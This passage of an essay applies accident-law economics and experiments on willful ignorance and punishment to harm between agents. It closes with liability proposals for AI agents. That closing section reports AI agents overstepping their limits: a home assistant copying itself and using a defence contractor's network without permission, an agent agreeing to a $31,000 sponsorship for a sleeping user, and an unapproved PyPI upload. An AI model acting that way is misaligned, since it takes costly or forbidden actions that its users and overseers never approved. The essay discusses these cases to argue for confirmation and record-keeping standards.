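Suppose B pays 4 to an indifferent A to run the slow job. A ends up with 11 instead of 10, and B loses 4 instead of 30, so both are better off. But the payment may attract other agents. Suppose a third agent, C, has the same two jobs as A but can make 10.5 on a link of its own. Without the payment, C has no reason to come to B's link, where the fast job would earn it only 10. If B pays 4 to any agent that runs the slow job instead of the fast one, C can make 11 there, so it moves to B's link and B has to pay it too.

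A penalty of 4 for a certain outage also makes A choose the slow job, but it leaves A with only 7. If A could make 8 on another link, A would move there. Payments and penalties can therefore lead A to make the same choice but have opposite effects on the number of agents like A.

Paying an A that profits from B's outages is riskier still, because the payment rewards A for being able to harm B and so gives it a reason to look for new ways to do it. If moving to the second link costs B 5, B will never pay an indifferent A more than 5, because it can threaten to leave. But an A that wants B offline can follow B to the second link and ask for payment again.

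B could instead pay for a lasting fix, such as software that slows A's jobs whenever B is on the link. B should also ask for evidence that the fast job is worth more to A, because an extortionist with no use for speed could easily claim to be an indifferent agent with a valuable job.

### The case for ignoring states of mind

*Liability for Accidents* (2005), Steven Shavell's survey of the economics of accident law, compares two rules. Under *strict liability*, injurers pay for all the harm they cause. Under the *negligence rule*, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. Neither rule requires a court to know whether the injurer wanted the harm.

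In the basic model, the injurer spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), and an accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society, x\*, minimises

x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both its care and the harm. Its own costs are the same as society's, so it chooses x\*.

Suppose the courts require x\* under the negligence rule. An injurer that spends x\* pays nothing for accidents, so spending more would waste money. If it spends less, it pays for accidents, and its expected total cost is at least x\* + p(x\*)h, which is more than x\*. So it also chooses x\*.

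The two rules affect how much of the activity the injurer does in different ways. Suppose A can use a filter that costs 1 per job and cuts the chance of an outage from 0.3 to 0.05. Each fast job then costs A and B a total of 2.5 (1 for the filter and 1.5 for B's expected loss), which is less than the 3 that a slow job costs A. Suppose also that A's first fast job of the day is worth 10 and each further one is worth 2 less than the one before.

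Under the negligence rule, A uses the filter and never pays for an outage. Each job costs A only 1, so it runs five, even though the fifth is worth 2 to A and costs 2.5 in total, including the average cost of outages. Under strict liability, A pays the full 2.5 per job on average, so it stops after four.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) developed the distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Most accident law uses the negligence rule, and courts reserve strict liability for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives. Shavell (2018) argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a serious mistake, because it excludes every common dangerous activity from strict liability.

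Strict liability is the strongest case for ignoring states of mind. If A has to pay B 30 for every outage, an indifferent A will take as much care as an A with a λ of 1. The court has to observe only the harm, so it doesn't need to estimate what A believed or how much it cared.

Strict liability even encourages care that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't easily make this part of the required standard, but a driver who pays for every accident has a reason to check anyway. The difference between a negligent A and a careful one is often attention, which is just as hard to observe.

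One objection is that strict liability lets an agent buy the right to do harm. If A gained 40 from B's outage, it would cause the outage and pay B the 30. That may be acceptable when A gains from speed and B is paid, but someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect will find it much less acceptable when A gains from B being offline.

### Precautions, hidden harm and retaliation

Suppose B could avoid an outage by moving to the second link at a cost of 1. This is cheaper than A's slow job, so the best outcome is for B to move. But if A has to compensate B in full, B has no reason to move. The usual legal remedy is a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which B gets nothing if it failed to take reasonable care of itself. The court then has to decide what B should have done, which is less simple than looking only at the harm.

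The defence doesn't fully solve the problem if both agents can also choose how often they use the link. Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on care can then give both the right incentives. An agent uses the link too much unless it bears the loss, and compensation only moves the loss between them. A could pay a fine to the state while B bore its own loss, which would give both a reason to use the link less. But B would then gain nothing by reporting A.

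None of this depends on A's state of mind, but how easily A can hide harm does. If B can trace only a quarter of the outages A causes, a payment of 30 for each traced outage costs A an average of only 7.5 per outage, and the payment would have to rise to 120 to bring the average back to 30. Using the same multiplier for every outage works only if all kinds are equally easy to trace. A can plan in advance to conceal an outage it intends, but not one it causes by slipping or forgetting.

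Suppose B traces every unplanned outage but only one planned outage in twenty. A payment of 30 is right for the unplanned ones, but deterring an A that gains 8 from a planned outage would take a payment above 160. Charging that much for every outage would make honest agents far too cautious and might bankrupt some of them. It makes more sense to charge more only when A caused the outage on purpose, if a court can identify purpose often enough.

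Retaliation is a bigger problem when B has no court and must impose penalties itself. A may see a penalty as an attack, especially if the outage was a slip and A believes it did nothing wrong. If B blocks A's jobs because it wrongly thinks A is hostile, A gains a reason to want B offline, even if it was indifferent before. B can reduce this risk by announcing its charges in advance and explaining what they are for.

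A severe harm may also lead B to overestimate A's carelessness. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) discusses Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery's finding that people infer more carelessness when a harm is severe.

### Reasons not to look

If B excused every outage that A didn't know it would cause, B would avoid penalising innocent agents, but A would have a reason to avoid finding out. The table shows an indifferent A's average payoff when A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B is on the link and can check, with a penalty of 30 and no deduction for checking.

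| Outages that A pays for | A runs the fast job without looking | A looks, then picks the better job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Only those it knew it would cause | 10 | 9.1 |
| Those it knew about or should have known about | 1 | 9.1 |
| All of them | 1 | 9.1 |

If A is held responsible only for outages it knew about, it gains 0.9 by not knowing, and would give up as much as that to have someone cover B's status light. If B goes further and excuses every outage A didn't cause on purpose, A is in the first row and can flood the link whenever it likes. The binary hypothesis leads to this result if B counts every unintended harm as an accident and forgives it.

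People avoid this sort of information even when nobody will penalise them. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed this in a 2007 experiment that many others have since repeated. One player chose between $6 and $5. Another person got $1 if the player took $6, and $5 if the player took $5. When players knew this, 74% took the $5.

In a second version, the other person's payoffs might be reversed, so that taking $6 was better for both. Players could click a button to find out, but 44% didn't. Among players whose interests conflicted with the other person's, only 37% took the $5.

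In the first version, a player could give up $1 to give somebody else $4 more, which is worth doing for anyone with a λ above 0.25. The same people should also have clicked the button, which was free and might have revealed such a chance. Yet far more people avoided the information than had chosen selfishly when they had it. For many of them, λ seems to depend on whether they can see the harm. B should therefore send A a message instead of relying on A to read the schedule.

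Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that some players had skipped the click simply because it took effort and delayed their payment. They gave players two folders, one with the information and one without, so that both choices took the same effort. Even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. In this small study of 54 students, 53% still chose not to know, and all of those took the extra dollar. The share who chose fairly when interests conflicted fell from 78% with full information to 22% when players could choose not to know.

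Larger reviews support the result but show that it varies a lot. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies and found that 45% of 3,332 participants stayed ignorant, with rates from 16% to 73%. People avoided information less when it was easy to get or when they saw it by default. Some studies found no effect, and some participants may not have been paying attention. *Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points.

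Ignorance also seems to work as an excuse. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014), a third person could punish players in a similar game. When the result was unfair, the third person punished players less if they hadn't looked than if they had looked and done the same thing. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, suggest defining these situations as ones in which it is hard to infer why someone acted. If that is right, selfish people exploit an observer's uncertainty about the grade. B can remove this advantage by penalising A for not looking when looking was easy.

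### Punishment as a lesson

The economists Pierpaolo Battigalli, Martin Dufwenberg and Alec Smith distinguish three ways a frustrated player may direct its anger. With simple anger, it lashes out at whoever is nearby, like a handyman who hits his thumb with a hammer and takes it out on his apprentice. A player that blames behaviour is angry with another player who could have left it better off by acting differently. A player that blames intentions considers how much worse off the other player *expected* to leave it.

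If B had expected no outage, the three kinds of anger would respond to its loss of 30 roughly as follows.

| A's state of mind | Simple anger | Blaming behaviour | Blaming intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knew it would cause the outage | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A put the risk at 0.3 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| A never noticed the risk | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| A slipped | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Simple anger leads B to punish slips, which may start a feud. If B blames only intentions, it excuses negligence and gives A a reason not to look for possible harms. Blaming behaviour is the best of the three for B, though B would also blame an A that had no way of knowing. Under all three, B can't tell whether A wanted the outage or merely expected it, so B would need other evidence to decide whether moving would help.

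People judge someone differently when deciding whether to punish them than when deciding whether to leave them. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, had one player divide $4 by rolling one of two dice. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving that player everything, and the fair die had a two-thirds chance of an even split. Some of the other players could then add money to the roller's payoff or take money away from it, while others could only stay with the roller or switch to a new one.

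Of the 31 people who could reward or punish, 14 took account of which die the roller had chosen, and 14 took account of how the money was divided. Of the 31 who could switch partners, 24 took account of the choice of die and only eight took account of the result. This makes sense when deciding whether to leave, because the choice of die is a better guide to what the roller will do next.

Martin and Cushman think that outcomes matter more for punishment because it evolved partly to teach. Even an accidental harm is an opportunity to show someone what to avoid. They accept that the lesson was useless here, since a roller who had chosen the fair die couldn't have done any better. (In an early version of the experiment, people who would have to play the same partner again hardly ever punished, because they feared retaliation.)

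In *One thought too few* (2024), Sarin and Cushman apply the idea of teaching to negligence, which they describe as a failure to bring a risk to mind. Alexander and Ferzan refused to blame the father who forgot the bath because people don't choose which thoughts come to mind. Sarin and Cushman reply that punishment can still make the right thought more likely next time. A man who has paid a large fine for leaving a gate open will probably think of the gate when he next goes out.

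Earlier experiments, reported in *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?*, suggest that bad outcomes are not the only reason people punish negligence. Participants punished negligent agents even when no harm followed, and punished them more than careful agents who caused harm. *Varieties of Negligence* (2026) adds that people judge a failure of thought by how it came about, including whether the agent lacked diligence.

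This gives B a reason to penalise a negligent A even if a message would solve the immediate problem. A would learn from the message that B is using the link this afternoon, but a penalty for not checking might teach A to check for everyone, including users who have no way to complain. Messages can also lose much of their effect within a few turns, as Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 did.

Penalties can teach A to be more careful only if A can learn from them. If A's software never changes in response to penalties, B should direct them at someone who can change the software. The argument also doesn't show that the negligent agent deserves to suffer, because the same reasoning would support punishing a blameless person if that would teach them to be even more careful.

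### A standard of care for AI agents

Penalising the right AI agent can be difficult, and a penalty on the wrong one won't deter the agent that caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult AIs from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the programs no longer exist.

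They propose companies that AIs would run and people would own. Such a company could hold money and computing power and would lose them if its AIs caused harm, so any AI that needed them for its goals would have a reason to take care. Like Ayres and Balkin's idea of treating AIs as risky agents without intentions, this proposal doesn't require anyone to decide whether an AI is conscious.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would ask whether the developer built the agent responsibly. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship that would have cost him about $31,000. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent must describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible or affect third parties, so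 Mythos 5 would presumably have needed permission before uploading its package to PyPI.

The standard also requires an agent to show how uncertain its advice is and to check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goals. Developers or operators must keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If the records are missing, a court can hold this against whoever controlled them, so a developer would have much less to gain from not knowing what its agent did.

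Courts could apply such a standard more easily than one based on an AI's beliefs, because they can check whether a confirmation step exists. But it has the weakness that Shavell found in the negligence rule. A developer that meets the standard doesn't pay for the harm its agents still cause, so it has too little reason to limit how many it runs. Yao also acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading them.

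*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes rules for cases where AI agents hire people to carry out parts of a crime. Users and the people their agents hire would be strictly liable for commonly known risks, and developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public. Anyone who knowingly bypassed an AI's safeguards would commit a separate offence based on intent. This separate offence seems justified, because people who bypass safeguards on purpose can also plan how to avoid being caught.
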